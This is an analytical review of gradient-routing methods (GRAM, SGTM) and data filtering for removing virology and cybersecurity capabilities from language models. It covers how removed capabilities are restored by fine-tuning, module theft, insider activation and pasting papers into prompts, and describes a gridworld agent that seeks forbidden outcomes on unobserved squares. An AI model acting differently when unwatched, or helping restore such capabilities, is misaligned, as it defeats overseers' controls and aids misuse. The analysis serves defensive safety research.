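Roland and colleagues ran the largest test with missing labels, using 400-million-parameter models and the four dual-use domains. They removed the labels from a random half of all the text, including general text, and trained three models with each method. For filtering and adapters, they treated the unlabeled half as general text. For GRAM, they ran each unlabeled batch through the core and all four modules and updated all of them.

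After ablation, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. This difference of 0.25 is much larger than the variation between runs, about 0.01. The filter had missed about 10 million tokens per domain, half of the total, and these brought its model most of the way to the baseline.

On general text, GRAM scored 0.96, the half-labeled filter 0.99, and a filtered model with perfect labels only 0.92. Roland and colleagues think the other models gained useful general knowledge from the target text. That is plausible, but a gap of 7% of a training run is large for text that made up 1% of the data.

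GRAM performed well here only with much narrower modules than usual and a slightly smaller core. Roland and colleagues don't explain why this helped. It may be because unlabeled general text now trained every module, so wide modules could have stored a lot of general knowledge, which the model would lose when those modules were ablated.

They also oversampled the labeled target text three or four times. The software could hardly have oversampled target text it couldn't identify, so labeled text probably made up 75% to 80% of the target text in training. That would have given the modules a clearer signal than "half the labels" suggests.

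More importantly, the experiment covered only the profile with all four modules deleted. An unlabeled virology paper updates the cybersecurity module as well as the virology module. Specialization should put most of the virology knowledge in the virology module, but if some ended up in the cybersecurity module, a customer with access to cybersecurity would get it too. Deleting every module at once would hide this. The result therefore supports using GRAM with poor labels for a public model, but it is weaker evidence for selling separate profiles, especially since nobody has reported whether such narrow modules are useful when switched on.

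### Errors that are not random

In the stories experiments and the GRAM test, the labels were missing at random. The labeled half of the virology papers therefore resembled the unlabeled half, and a module that had specialized on the labeled half was well prepared for the rest. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text, so the examples they miss differ systematically from the ones they label. For example, a classifier trained on English research papers might overlook Russian papers, laboratory notes, forum posts, scanned tables or instructions written in code words.

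Absorption might fail under these conditions. In the two-unit layer, the virology unit helps with an unlabeled paper because labeled and unlabeled papers both set the second input to 1. If Russian virology papers instead used a third input that only the core unit receives, *c* would have no effect on them, and the core unit would have to learn all of their content. Whether a real module absorbs Russian virology depends on how much the network uses the same features for Russian and English virology. Larger models may share more features across languages and formats, which would help, but no localization experiment has tested this.

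At equal recall, selective errors can do much more harm than random ones. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a statistical study from outside the field, gives an example with job postings that a language model had labeled as remote or not. The model's errors shrank an estimated effect from its true value of 0.150 to 0.086. With the same number of misses spread at random, the estimate was 0.128, so the selective misses biased it about three times as much. That ratio may not carry over to pretraining, but the example is a reason not to treat GRAM's 0.60 as a forecast for a real classifier.

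Some of Cloud and colleagues' experiments come closer to testing systematic errors. In the 700-million-parameter model, they routed only 20 words and word fragments, and the effect extended to biology text with those words left out. In a 303-million-parameter model, they routed a single token, "California", to one of the numbers that pass from layer to layer. After training, the tokens most closely associated with this number included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. Routing a few labeled words can therefore also affect related material. But words with similar uses have similar representations in any language model, and Sacramento is much closer to California than a coded forum post is to a journal article.

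Another experiment tested a case in which the network could tell whether a label was available. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid and could end an episode on a diamond, which was the goal, or on a ghost. The training software recorded which one the agent had reached only if that square was under observation, as it was in some episodes. The agent could see in advance which squares were observed. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid ghosts on observed squares and to seek out nearby ghosts on unobserved ones.

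With gradient routing, observed episodes trained either a diamond module or a ghost module, and unobserved episodes could update both. Steering the agent with the diamond module alone worked reasonably well even when only 1% of squares were observed. At 5%, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much observation. So absorption can work even when labeled and unlabeled cases visibly differ. But the observed squares were chosen at random, and the ghosts were the same whether or not they were observed. Virology text that goes unlabeled may also differ from labeled text in content.

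Researchers could test this directly by labeling only English journal articles on virology, leaving papers in other languages and informal text unlabeled, and measuring the ablated model on each kind of text separately, using carefully checked labels. At 400 million parameters, each run would take less than 1% of the compute used for GRAM's 5-billion-parameter run. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether GRAM's advantage with missing labels persists beyond the conditions they studied, and no published experiment appears to have tried errors of this kind in pretraining.

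Another option is to avoid labeling the pretraining corpus at all. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model and moves hazardous knowledge into new, removable experts by training on separate collections of target and general text. This needs a good sample of the target domain instead of a label for every document. But the sample can have gaps, and hazardous knowledge it doesn't cover might stay in the original experts.

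### Deciding what counts as a target domain

Even a perfect classifier needs a definition of the target domain, and the experiments so far have used convenient ones. Roland and colleagues labeled text by its source. For virology, they used a set of papers from Europe PMC, a library of life-science research. For cybersecurity, they used every paper they sampled from three computer-science categories (cryptography and security, networking, and operating systems). A paper on faster file storage could therefore count as cybersecurity, while a web page about breaking into a computer counted as general text.

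The "perfect" labels in GRAM's main experiments were perfect only by this definition. The general data for the 800-million-parameter model included 13.4 billion tokens of educational web pages. If 0.3% of that text was about viruses, it contained as much virology as the virology set. Comparing GRAM with filtering wouldn't reveal this, because both methods trained their general parameters on the same web pages.

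For a real deployment, someone would have to decide whether virology includes vaccine design, the history of epidemics or public-health advice. A broad definition is easier to accept with localization than with filtering, because vetted users can still be given the virology module. But everyone else loses whatever the definition covers, and labeling mistakes may affect some groups more than others. Cloud and colleagues cite evidence that automated toxicity filters have excluded valuable text from marginalized groups.

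None of the localization papers proposes who should draw these boundaries. By default the developer would draw them, with whatever advice it chose to take from virologists or governments. It would also have to decide before pretraining, because moving a topic from the core to a module afterwards would mean retraining the model or using methods that work on finished models.

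## Which capabilities can be separated from general ability

Labeling texts helps confine a capability only if the model learns that capability from the labeled texts. A model learns a virus's incubation period from documents that state it, but it might learn to find flaws in software from millions of ordinary programs unrelated to attacks. In that case, the capability would remain in the general parameters even if every label were correct.

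### Knowledge and skill

Knowledge here means what a model learns from identifiable documents, such as the properties of a pathogen or the steps of a published procedure. Skill means an ability that a model develops gradually from many varied examples and can apply to cases that no document describes.

A flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, shows that a dangerous skill may need little specialist knowledge. FFmpeg divides each picture into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The table can hold numbers only up to 65,535, which FFmpeg also uses to mean "no slice yet", but the counter that numbers the slices can go higher. If someone builds a picture with 65,536 slices, counted from 0, the last is numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty entry as a real neighboring slice and writes outside the memory set aside for the picture.

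Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, found this flaw, which human reviewers and automated testing tools had missed for 16 years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) points out that a model can't have memorized a flaw nobody knew about. Understanding the flaw takes everyday programming knowledge of how computers store numbers and how C programs usually fill a table.

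Most real tasks mix knowledge and skill. Mythos Preview also wrote an attack on the file server of the FreeBSD operating system. The attack used return-oriented programming, which combines fragments of code already present in the target. Security researchers have written about this technique for years, so a model that had never read their work might have done worse at writing the attack, even if it could still find the flaw.

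### What entanglement means

Roland and colleagues informally define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. Suppose a dangerous task requires three components, A, B and C, each a piece of knowledge or a skill. If wanted tasks need only A and B, a developer can prevent the dangerous task by removing C, without harming the wanted ones. But if one wanted task needs A, another needs B and a third needs C, the dangerous capability is entangled with wanted ones, because removing any component would break a wanted task.

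Real components weaken by degrees, so entanglement should be defined as an amount. The definition starts from the highest level of dangerous performance that would be acceptable in a public model. Of all possible models at or below this level, however they were produced, one is best at the wanted tasks. Entanglement is how much worse that model is at those tasks than an unrestricted model trained with the same compute. If there is no difference, the developer can remove the dangerous capability without losing performance on the wanted tasks.

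An experiment measures the damage done by one method, which can overstate the entanglement because a better method might do less damage. Roland and colleagues are referring to entanglement that no method could avoid when they warn that clean separation may be impossible "regardless of method".

Entanglement can show up in two ways when the module is ablated, depending on where training stored the component that the dangerous capability shares with wanted domains. If that component is in the module, ablation removes the dangerous capability but also damages the wanted domains. If it is in the core, the dangerous capability survives ablation, though the wanted domains are unharmed. Changing how often target text updates the core only changes which of these problems occurs.

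Average loss can hide both damage to related knowledge and abilities that remain after ablation. GRAM's score on general text combines web pages, papers and code, so damage confined to immunology could easily go unnoticed. In the target domain, ablation mainly made specialist words harder to predict, as one would expect if the model had lost facts and vocabulary. The model may still be able to reason through an experiment or an attack.

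### Virology in papers and in the laboratory

GRAM's virology module learned from virology papers of all kinds, so it holds whatever they contained about both vaccines and weapons. Ablating the module removes both, and a vetted laboratory gets both back. GRAM therefore only has to separate virology from everything else, which it did about as well as filtering, judged by prediction of virology papers. Separating the harmful parts of virology from the useful parts may well be impossible, and this approach doesn't require it.

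Someone trying to make a pathogen may be limited by laboratory skill, though, rather than by the ability to predict papers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) hypothesizes that laboratory skill is one of the main bottlenecks for novices, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which practitioners gain from experience and rarely write down.

OpenAI tests this with questions about laboratory procedures that are not available online. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had used, introduced realistic mistakes and described the failed results, which gave 156 questions. Astra got 48% right, compared with 36% for an expert at the 80th percentile. On a similar test with errors in well-known published procedures, Astra got 41% and the 80th-percentile expert got 54%. Counting Astra's refusals as correct answers raises its scores to 63% on the first test and 45% on the second.

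Astra did worse against the experts on the published procedures than on the other test, although it should have done better on them if it were mostly recalling documents. This is weak evidence, because the two tests differ in difficulty and used different experts, but it suggests that troubleshooting skill extends beyond the particular procedures a model has read. A model could build up such a skill from biology papers as a whole, in which case localization might capture it, but only with a broad enough label. Keeping cells alive and handling DNA samples are routine throughout biology, so a virology label would leave most of the text about them in the core.

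More advanced biological work may depend even less on virology papers. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model predicts which variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. The model receives 5,000 measured examples and numerical descriptions from a specialized protein model, and it can search the web and write and run code. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the measurements, compared with 0.29 for a simple baseline and OpenAI's provisional threshold for concern of 0.60. Much of this task is data analysis, so deleting a virology module would not affect the model's programming skill or its outside tools.

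### What medicine and chemistry lose

The SGTM experiment on Wikipedia gives some idea of how removing biology from a model affects neighboring fields. The strict filter did the most damage to medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science, but mostly because it also removed the articles on those subjects. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how entangled those fields are with biology.

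The weak filter's 7% compute penalty on these subjects is more informative, because that model was trained on all the medical articles and lacked only the biology ones. But the penalty probably understates the harm, since the extra training on other text had put the model 10% ahead on general knowledge. If the neighboring subjects would otherwise have gained as much, the missing biology set them back about 17 percentage points. Shilov and colleagues expected some loss here, since biology articles help a model learn medicine.

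The same subtraction for SGTM gives 33 points (38% on neighboring subjects minus 5% on general knowledge), about twice the damage the filter did. Labeled biology articles didn't train the general parameters in either model, apart from mislabeled text, so something else must account for the difference.

Absorption is the likely cause. In the Wikipedia run, 90% of the articles outside biology counted as unlabeled, so they could update the removable parameters. If the biology in a medical article was absorbed there, ablation deleted it, while the filtered model kept it. This deletion is what the method intends for safety, and SGTM did remove slightly more biology than the filter, but it also makes the model less useful for medical questions. The absorption that protects against missing labels may therefore cause localization to damage neighboring fields more than filtering does.

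The filter removed nearly as much biology as SGTM but had a 7% penalty on neighboring subjects rather than 38%, so SGTM's figure doesn't measure how entangled biology is with those subjects. Nobody knows whether the last few points of removal have to do so much harm. Both figures are also averages over three subjects, and the penalty may have been much larger for medicine than for earth science.

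Deleting a narrower target should do less damage to the model's general ability. Virology is a small part of biology, so deleting it should leave most medical knowledge intact. But a narrower target also leaves more of the skills the dangerous task requires outside the module, such as the laboratory skills discussed above.

### Lisp as a stand-in

Lisp was the odd one out among GRAM's target domains because nobody considers it dangerous. It stood in for a specialist codebase.

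A private codebase is a good test of whether a capability can be separated from general ability. It is full of function names and conventions that occur nowhere else, and the developer knows exactly which files contain them. Most of what a model needs from those files is factual knowledge rather than skill. A company could plausibly train one model on its own code and ship outsiders a version without the module that stores this knowledge.

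The Lisp result is evidence that localization can isolate a specialized body of code, but it provides little evidence about whether localization can isolate the ability to attack software. A model without the Lisp module was still trained on a lot of code in other languages, so it should still be able to work with loops, recursion and memory. Losing the syntax and library names of one language makes the model worse at predicting Lisp but doesn't remove its programming skill, and neither GRAM nor filtering was meant to remove that skill.

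### Cybersecurity papers and attacks

GRAM's cybersecurity data came closer to the subject of hacking but not to its practice, because it consisted of research papers. Ordinary code stayed in the core, so everything a programmer would need to understand the FFmpeg flaw could have ended up in the general parameters. The experiment shows that a model can lose much of its ability to predict security papers. It couldn't test whether attacking skill would be lost too, because models with 800 million or even 5 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, almost certainly had very little of that skill to begin with.

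The best public information on where frontier models get such skill comes from their developers. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements make the model better at patching flaws and at exploiting them.

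Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post by an outside researcher, disputes part of this account. The researcher suspects that the gains came mainly from explicit reinforcement learning. Whether the skill came from general improvement or deliberate reinforcement learning, a developer couldn't have isolated it just by labeling security papers in the pretraining corpus.

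OpenAI's public account of Astra's origins is more general. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model as a whole to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, with no separate explanation for cybersecurity. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported significant advances in cybersecurity and agentic coding (programming over many steps with little supervision) at the same time. This is consistent with a common source but doesn't establish one.

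One of OpenAI's tests does help distinguish skill from memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. The models might have read about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. These flaws had become public only between June and August 2026 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra scored 39% on the new version and Sol scored 5.5%.

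Losing help from memory may explain some of the drop, and a harder set of flaws may explain some of it too. But Astra's sevenfold lead over Sol is very unlikely to come from having read about these flaws, and Astra also found and used two unreported flaws during the test. General knowledge of how browsers work and how people attack them probably helped, and localization might be able to separate that knowledge from general ability.

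### Skills without a label

If Anthropic's account is right, the developer has no useful label to apply in pretraining, because the relevant text is ordinary code. Routing all of it into a module would produce a public model that can't program, which few developers would accept. Finding flaws is also a useful skill in itself. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* notes that a request to find vulnerabilities in code can come from someone who wants to fix it or from someone who wants to attack it.

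Training exercises are easier to label when a developer builds them to teach a specific capability. OpenAI has described GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, as the first it trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*. A developer who builds exercises for this purpose knows which ones they are and could route their updates into removable parameters, much as Ward and colleagues did with cheating during reinforcement learning. But ordinary programming exercises would still train the general parameters, and Anthropic's account implies that general coding ability can be enough to find vulnerabilities.

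That account is the developer's explanation, not the result of a controlled experiment. Mythos Preview presumably read plenty of security text in pretraining, and only a comparison with a similar model trained without that text could show how much the text contributed. Opus 4.6 is some evidence that the components can be separated, since it was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. But by Anthropic's account, general improvements closed that gap in the next model, so confining knowledge of attack techniques to a module might not be enough to preserve it.

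### What a partial loss is worth

Localization doesn't have to remove every component of a dangerous task to be useful. Suppose that a task has four steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole task in about 66% of attempts. If ablation lowers its success on one step to 30%, it completes the task in about 22% of attempts, and an attacker needs about 4.6 tries on average instead of 1.5. (This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can't supply the missing knowledge in some other way.)

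How much the extra tries matter depends on the money, time and materials each one takes. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times to look for flaws in OpenBSD, another operating system, for less than $20,000, or under $20 a run. At that price, tripling the number of runs would barely slow an attacker. A failed laboratory experiment, however, can waste weeks of work and scarce materials, and a novice may not be able to tell which step went wrong.

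Biology is therefore a better candidate for localization than cybersecurity, because more of what a novice needs is written in documents that a classifier can find, and even incomplete removal hinders an attacker. Natively unlearnable models provide some evidence for the first reason, since facts stated in only one Wikipedia article mostly disappeared when that article's parameters were removed. In cybersecurity, removing a module might still withhold specialist attack techniques, but developers would be unwise to rely on it to stop a strong programming model from finding security flaws.

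## Whether removal holds against capable adversaries

Deleting a module makes a model worse at virology. How much safer this makes the public version depends on how hard it is for someone else to restore that ability.

### Removal and suppression

A model might store a thousand facts about viruses and have one internal switch that lets those facts reach its output. If a developer turns the switch off, the model fails every question about viruses. But an attacker might turn it back on by training the model on a handful of examples, and all the facts would then return, including those that weren't in the examples. The developer has only suppressed the knowledge. To remove it, the developer would have to delete the facts themselves, so that an attacker had to supply each one again. Cloud and colleagues make the same distinction when they define robust unlearning, which requires that the model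 lack the internal mechanisms or knowledge for a task, not merely perform badly at it.

Real models have no such switch to inspect, so testers simulate an attack. They fine-tune the model on some target text and measure its loss on other target text. Any model gets better at virology by training on virology, so a fall in loss doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there. The fairest comparison is with a filtered model, which never had the knowledge. If the ablated model needs as much retraining as the filtered one to reach the same loss, the developer has probably removed the knowledge, but if it needs much less, some of the knowledge probably survived.

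When testers restore a removed capability, the data and computation they used set an upper bound on what recovery requires, since a better method might need less. Passing such a test therefore doesn't prove that the removal will hold against a stronger attack. A developer can claim at most that removal has increased the data and computation known attacks need by a measured factor.

Even perfect removal makes an attack only so much harder, because an attacker can always teach the model the subject again. One of the comparison methods in the GRAM experiments gives a rough idea of how much training this takes. Roland and colleagues took an 800-million-parameter model trained only on general data, froze it, and trained adapters on the 40 million tokens of virology mixed with about as much general text. The resulting model scored about 0.95 on virology. They did this as developers, but an attacker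 with the same virology papers could do it to any open-weights model.

The extra training used roughly 0.5% as many tokens as pretraining. For GRAM's 5-billion-parameter model, the same share would be about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, perhaps half a day on one modern data-center GPU. For a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would be 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more compute than most individuals could obtain, though a government or a large company could. The share might differ at that scale, so these figures are only rough.

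### What each adversary starts with

A user of a hosted model can only send prompts. If the servers don't run the virology module for that user's account, no jailbreak can reach the knowledge in it. Roland and colleagues therefore argue that restricting a capability gives stronger assurance than steering the model's behavior or classifying requests. Their experiments don't test this against jailbreaks, because the GRAM models are raw text predictors with no refusals to bypass. A jailbreak could still draw out any virology knowledge that leaked into the core. Customers who can fine-tune the hosted model gain some of the power of someone who holds the weights, although the company can inspect their training data.

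Someone who downloads ablated weights can fine-tune them in private for as long as they can afford to. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting dual-use modules before an open release, and their recovery tests simulate this kind of attacker. The developer can't recall the weights after release, so the protection also has to withstand methods that don't exist yet.

Localization is weakest against a thief who steals the complete weights, including the modules, because the thief can switch the virology module on without any training.

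A developer who serves vetted laboratories as well as the public has to keep the virology capability somewhere, whichever method it uses. With filtering, the capability is in a separate model on separate machines, and the public model has no virology module to steal. With localization, once the ablated weights are public, a thief needs only the module. In the 5-billion-parameter model, one module has 351 million parameters, or about 0.7 gigabytes at two bytes each, compared with 10 gigabytes for a whole model. The stolen module might fit less well if the developer has since post-trained the public version. A developer who wants only the public version can avoid the problem by destroying the modules after training, along with every saved checkpoint that contains them.

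An employee who controls the serving software might be able to switch a module on with one setting, without stealing anything, for personal use or for a paying customer. A filtered model has no such setting. Keeping the modules on separate machines would help here too, and the developer could require a second person to approve loading one.

The module could also help catch misuse. Cloud and colleagues suggest watching for strong activity in a localized part of the network as a sign that the model is using the capability. A company could use this to record which accounts used the virology capability and when, provided the insider couldn't edit the record.

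### Retraining on two biology texts

After Cloud and colleagues retrained their ablated 700-million-parameter model on two biology texts, its loss was still 0.18 above the original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on web pages. Biology may have lagged because the model had less material to learn from: the earlier repair used 32 steps of training on web pages, while the retraining repeated the same two texts for 20 steps. When Cloud and colleagues reran the test with the model's ordinary training mixture, which contains some of the biology text, the loss on web pages fell almost to its original level, while the loss on biology stayed about 0.1 above. That still favors removal, but by a smaller margin. Without a filtered model for comparison, it's hard to know how much of the margin to expect from complete removal.

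Cloud and colleagues did have a filtered model in their smaller experiment on forest stories, and with complete labels it resisted retraining best. Retraining undid most of the effect of RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its internal representations of target text. Gradient routing alone was no better than RMU after the correction for general damage, but a model given both methods resisted retraining better than with either alone. A developer might therefore gain more from combining localization with a second defense than from perfecting localization.

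### How long SGTM holds out

Shilov and colleagues attacked each 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model by fine-tuning all its parameters on an equal mixture of biology and other text. They counted the steps until the model's loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model trained on all the data.

| Model | Steps to full recovery | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model after RMU | 50 | 13 million |
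| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Shilov and colleagues emphasize that retraining the SGTM model took seven times as many steps as retraining the RMU model. They ran only one post-hoc method with one group of settings, so this result applies to RMU as they used it, and another method might do better or worse. The comparison with filtering is more informative. By the same measure, the SGTM model was as hard to retrain as a model that had never trained on articles labeled as biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science.

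Biology made up 3.7% of a corpus of 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million tokens. To restore biology knowledge in the SGTM model, the testers used two thirds as much biology text as the corpus contained, so they were more or less teaching the subject again. With RMU they needed only about a tenth as much as the corpus contained, which is hard to explain unless most of the knowledge was still in the model.

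The attack took 350 steps, compared with 9,689 for pretraining. Batches were the same size, so it used about 3.6% as much compute. Anyone who has the text can restore the capability with a small fraction of the compute used to create it, and published biology is easy to get.

SGTM had left the model slightly worse at general knowledge, and a weaker model might be slower to learn anything. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the attack on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models (8,500 steps for the weak filter and 8,000 for the strict one), whose general knowledge was about as poor as the finished SGTM model's. The SGTM model recovered in about as many steps as the weakly filtered model, and its loss on biology stayed above the strictly filtered model's for roughly the first 100 steps. General weakness therefore can't account for all of its resistance to the attack.

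But the SGTM model's biology loss initially fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, before the two curves met. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that ablation had erased some of the biology only superficially. SGTM apparently removed most of the biology knowledge but only suppressed a little of it. The suppressed knowledge could matter to an attacker who stops early, which the number of steps to full recovery doesn't measure.

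### GRAM against a limited attacker

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM by giving the attacker a fixed amount of data and measuring how far the model recovered. On Simple Stories, they fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 sequences from each removed topic, about 33,000 tokens per topic. For the post-hoc comparison, they used MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible when predicting target text.

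The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the share of the gap to the ordinary model's score of 1 that fine-tuning closed.

| Model | Ratio on removed topics | After fine-tuning | Share of the gap regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |

The results for GRAM and filtering are too close to tell apart. MaxEnt initially removed less and then lost nearly all of that removal, although its scores varied more between runs, by about ±0.05. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues conclude in their blog post that MaxEnt learns to suppress capabilities rather than remove them. They tuned its main settings separately for each profile, so careless use of the method probably doesn't explain the result.

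The filtered model had never trained on these topics, yet training on 33,000 tokens closed two fifths of the gap. Much of the difference between stories about aliens and other children's stories may be a small vocabulary that any competent model learns quickly. The test may therefore be a poor guide to how well removal holds for a subject like virology, which should take longer to learn.

Adding more modules weakened the protection. With 20 target topics instead of 4, the score on removed topics after fine-tuning rose from about 0.71 to 0.84. Kept topics scored around 0.90, so an attacker with very little data could make a model without a module score almost as well as one with it. A developer who divides virology into many narrow permissions might have the same problem.

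For the dual-use domains, the attacker had about half a million tokens from each removed domain (512 sequences of 1,024 tokens). Fine-tuning made up to 200 passes over this sample and stopped when the loss on held-out text no longer improved. The attack was scored by its best result, so the attacker was limited by data rather than computing time. At 800 million parameters, GRAM again resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt's effect.

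MaxEnt's failure makes GRAM's success more convincing. Half a million tokens brought back most of the knowledge MaxEnt had hidden, so the same sample would probably have brought back GRAM's virology knowledge if its core still held a lot of it.

These results are all average losses over a whole domain, but few attackers need all the knowledge in a domain. Someone who needs help with one procedure might fine-tune on a few documents about it. The average loss on virology would hardly change, even if the model had become much more useful for that procedure. Estimates based on restoring an entire subject may therefore overstate how much fine-tuning a determined attacker needs.

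### A fixed budget against growing models

In the series from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, fine-tuning recovered less of the removed capability as the models grew, with both GRAM and filtering. Roland and colleagues describe this as growing robustness, but the attacker had half a million tokens at every size, while the training data grew with the model.

| Parameters | Tokens per domain in pretraining | Attacker's sample as a share |
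|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2.4 million | 22% |
| 200 million | 10 million | 5% |
| 800 million | 40 million | 1.3% |
| 5 billion | 250 million | 0.2% |

For the smallest model, the attacker had about 22% as much text on each domain as the ordinary model had trained on, but that share was about a hundred times smaller for the largest. The ratio compares the attacked model with an ordinary one trained on all of that text, so the same sample would close less of the gap at larger sizes even if larger models were no harder to retrain. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this trend is expected because the share shrinks. To keep the share at 22%, they would have needed to give the attacker about 55 million tokens for the 5-billion-parameter model.

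A fixed budget suits an attacker whose material is scarce, such as someone with a few private laboratory notebooks, but not one who can download the published literature. Roland and colleagues say their test models a limited adversary. They expect an attacker with much more data or computation to recover some of the capability, even from filtered models.

The comparison between GRAM and filtering is fair because both were tested with the same budget at each size. It is less sensitive at the top of the range, however, because the scaling series didn't include MaxEnt. Half a million tokens were enough to expose suppressed knowledge at 800 million parameters, but nothing in the series shows whether they would be enough at 5 billion. The series also kept virology, so the evidence about restoring it comes from tests at 800 million parameters.

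A better test would increase the attacker's data until the model fully recovered the removed capability, as Shilov and colleagues did, and repeat this at several model sizes. That would show whether the cost of recovery grows as fast as the cost of pretraining. If it does, large models would be well protected against attackers with modest resources. If bigger models relearn from proportionally fewer examples, much of the apparent gain with scale could disappear.

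### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Language models can use information in a prompt without being retrained, so a user could paste in virology papers and ask questions about them. Neither localization nor filtering removes the general ability to read a paper and reason about it. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which filtered models were vulnerable to this approach, and they expect SGTM to be vulnerable too. They see localization as one layer of defense among several.

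Localization should work best on knowledge that a model learns from identifiable documents, but an attacker can restore that knowledge by putting those documents in the prompt. An attacker would find it harder to supply troubleshooting skill this way, but that skill is also difficult to confine to a module in the first place.

The attacker still has to know which documents matter, and novices may not. A model with web search could pick out those documents for them, so a developer who removed virology knowledge from a model would also have to control what it can look up. The GRAM experiments couldn't test any of this because their models could read only about a tenth of a typical paper at a time.

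A reader of the blog post by Roland and colleagues raised a broader version of the problem, asking whether GRAM would still be useful once models could keep learning after release and work out any missing knowledge for themselves. The reply was that GRAM approximates data filtering, so the same doubt applies to filtering, and that both remain worthwhile. The two reasons given mainly concern knowledge supplied in the prompt. The first is that the developer of a closed model can monitor users' inputs and flag dangerous material before the model gives instructions. The second is that a model that never learned virology has to read perhaps millions of tokens before it can help, which takes computation that a model with the knowledge doesn't need.

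The point about monitoring is stronger, because a long run of virology papers in a prompt is easier to notice than a short, cleverly worded question. But noticing it requires a classifier, the kind of external safeguard that localization was supposed to make less important. That classifier would also have to distinguish attackers from scientists who paste in papers for ordinary reasons. If the weights are open, attackers can run the model themselves, and no one monitors their prompts.

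The computation is a small obstacle. By the usual estimates, a model performs about 2 operations per parameter to read a token and 6 to train on one, so reading a million tokens takes about as much computation as training on 330,000. An attacker with enough computing power for the fine-tuning in the GRAM tests also has enough for this. The model has to reread the tokens in each new conversation unless the server saves its intermediate results, but that is unlikely to deter someone making a pathogen.

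### Learning and re-deriving what is missing

Continual learning, which the answer left aside, could be harder to defend against. If a deployed model kept updating its parameters from its conversations, every user could in effect fine-tune it. The developer could label the new text and keep virology out of the updates, but would again depend on a classifier. Absorption wouldn't help, because the public version has no virology module. Whatever the classifier missed would go into the core, as it would in a filtered model.

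Whether a model can re-derive deleted knowledge depends on the kind of knowledge. A virus's incubation period is a measurement, so a model can't arrive at it by reasoning alone. But it may be able to work out why a certain mutation weakens a protein from general biochemistry, which stays in the core. A more capable model could presumably work out more such explanations, and with web access it could look up measurements. Deleting a module may therefore give less protection with each new generation of models, even if training confines the domain equally well each time. To measure the remaining protection, the developer would have to repeat the recovery tests on each new model and give the attacker the same search and programming tools that its users will have.

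## Data filtering and adapters as alternatives

Most experiments so far have used filtering as the standard for localization to match. The usual reason to choose localization, which is more complicated, is that filtering takes a separate pretraining run for each capability profile. But a developer can also get several profiles from a single filtered run by pretraining one model without the target data and then teaching it each target domain through a small, detachable adapter. If this works as well as GRAM, offering several access tiers without separate pretraining runs is no longer an argument for gradient routing.

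### How a filtering pipeline works

A pretraining corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents, so a filtering pipeline usually starts with a test that takes very little compute and runs a more demanding one only on documents that fail the first. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of open-weights models.

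EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* first filtered its pretraining documents with a keyword list. A language model extracted specialist terms from 15,231 papers on risky biology and then checked each term for relevance, which left 6,178 terms. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus. The keyword lookup took almost no computation and cleared about 92% of the documents. The corpus contained more than 400 million documents, according to the project's blog post.

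This keyword list is the hazardous-biology filter that Shilov and colleagues cite, with 98% recall but only 44% precision, so it also flags a lot of harmless text. In the second stage, a small text classifier determines which flagged documents to keep. Because most of the labeled examples were scientific papers, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles so that the classifier would also recognize the content in those forms. This partly addresses labeling errors that aren't random, but it covers only the forms the developer thought of.

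Deleting documents also changes the mix of the remaining data. If a filter drops 8% of the documents and most of those are scientific, the model trains on less science of every kind. In one of their setups, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the deleted documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved. They also repeated a little of the filtered models' data so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

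### Deep Ignorance at 6.9 billion parameters

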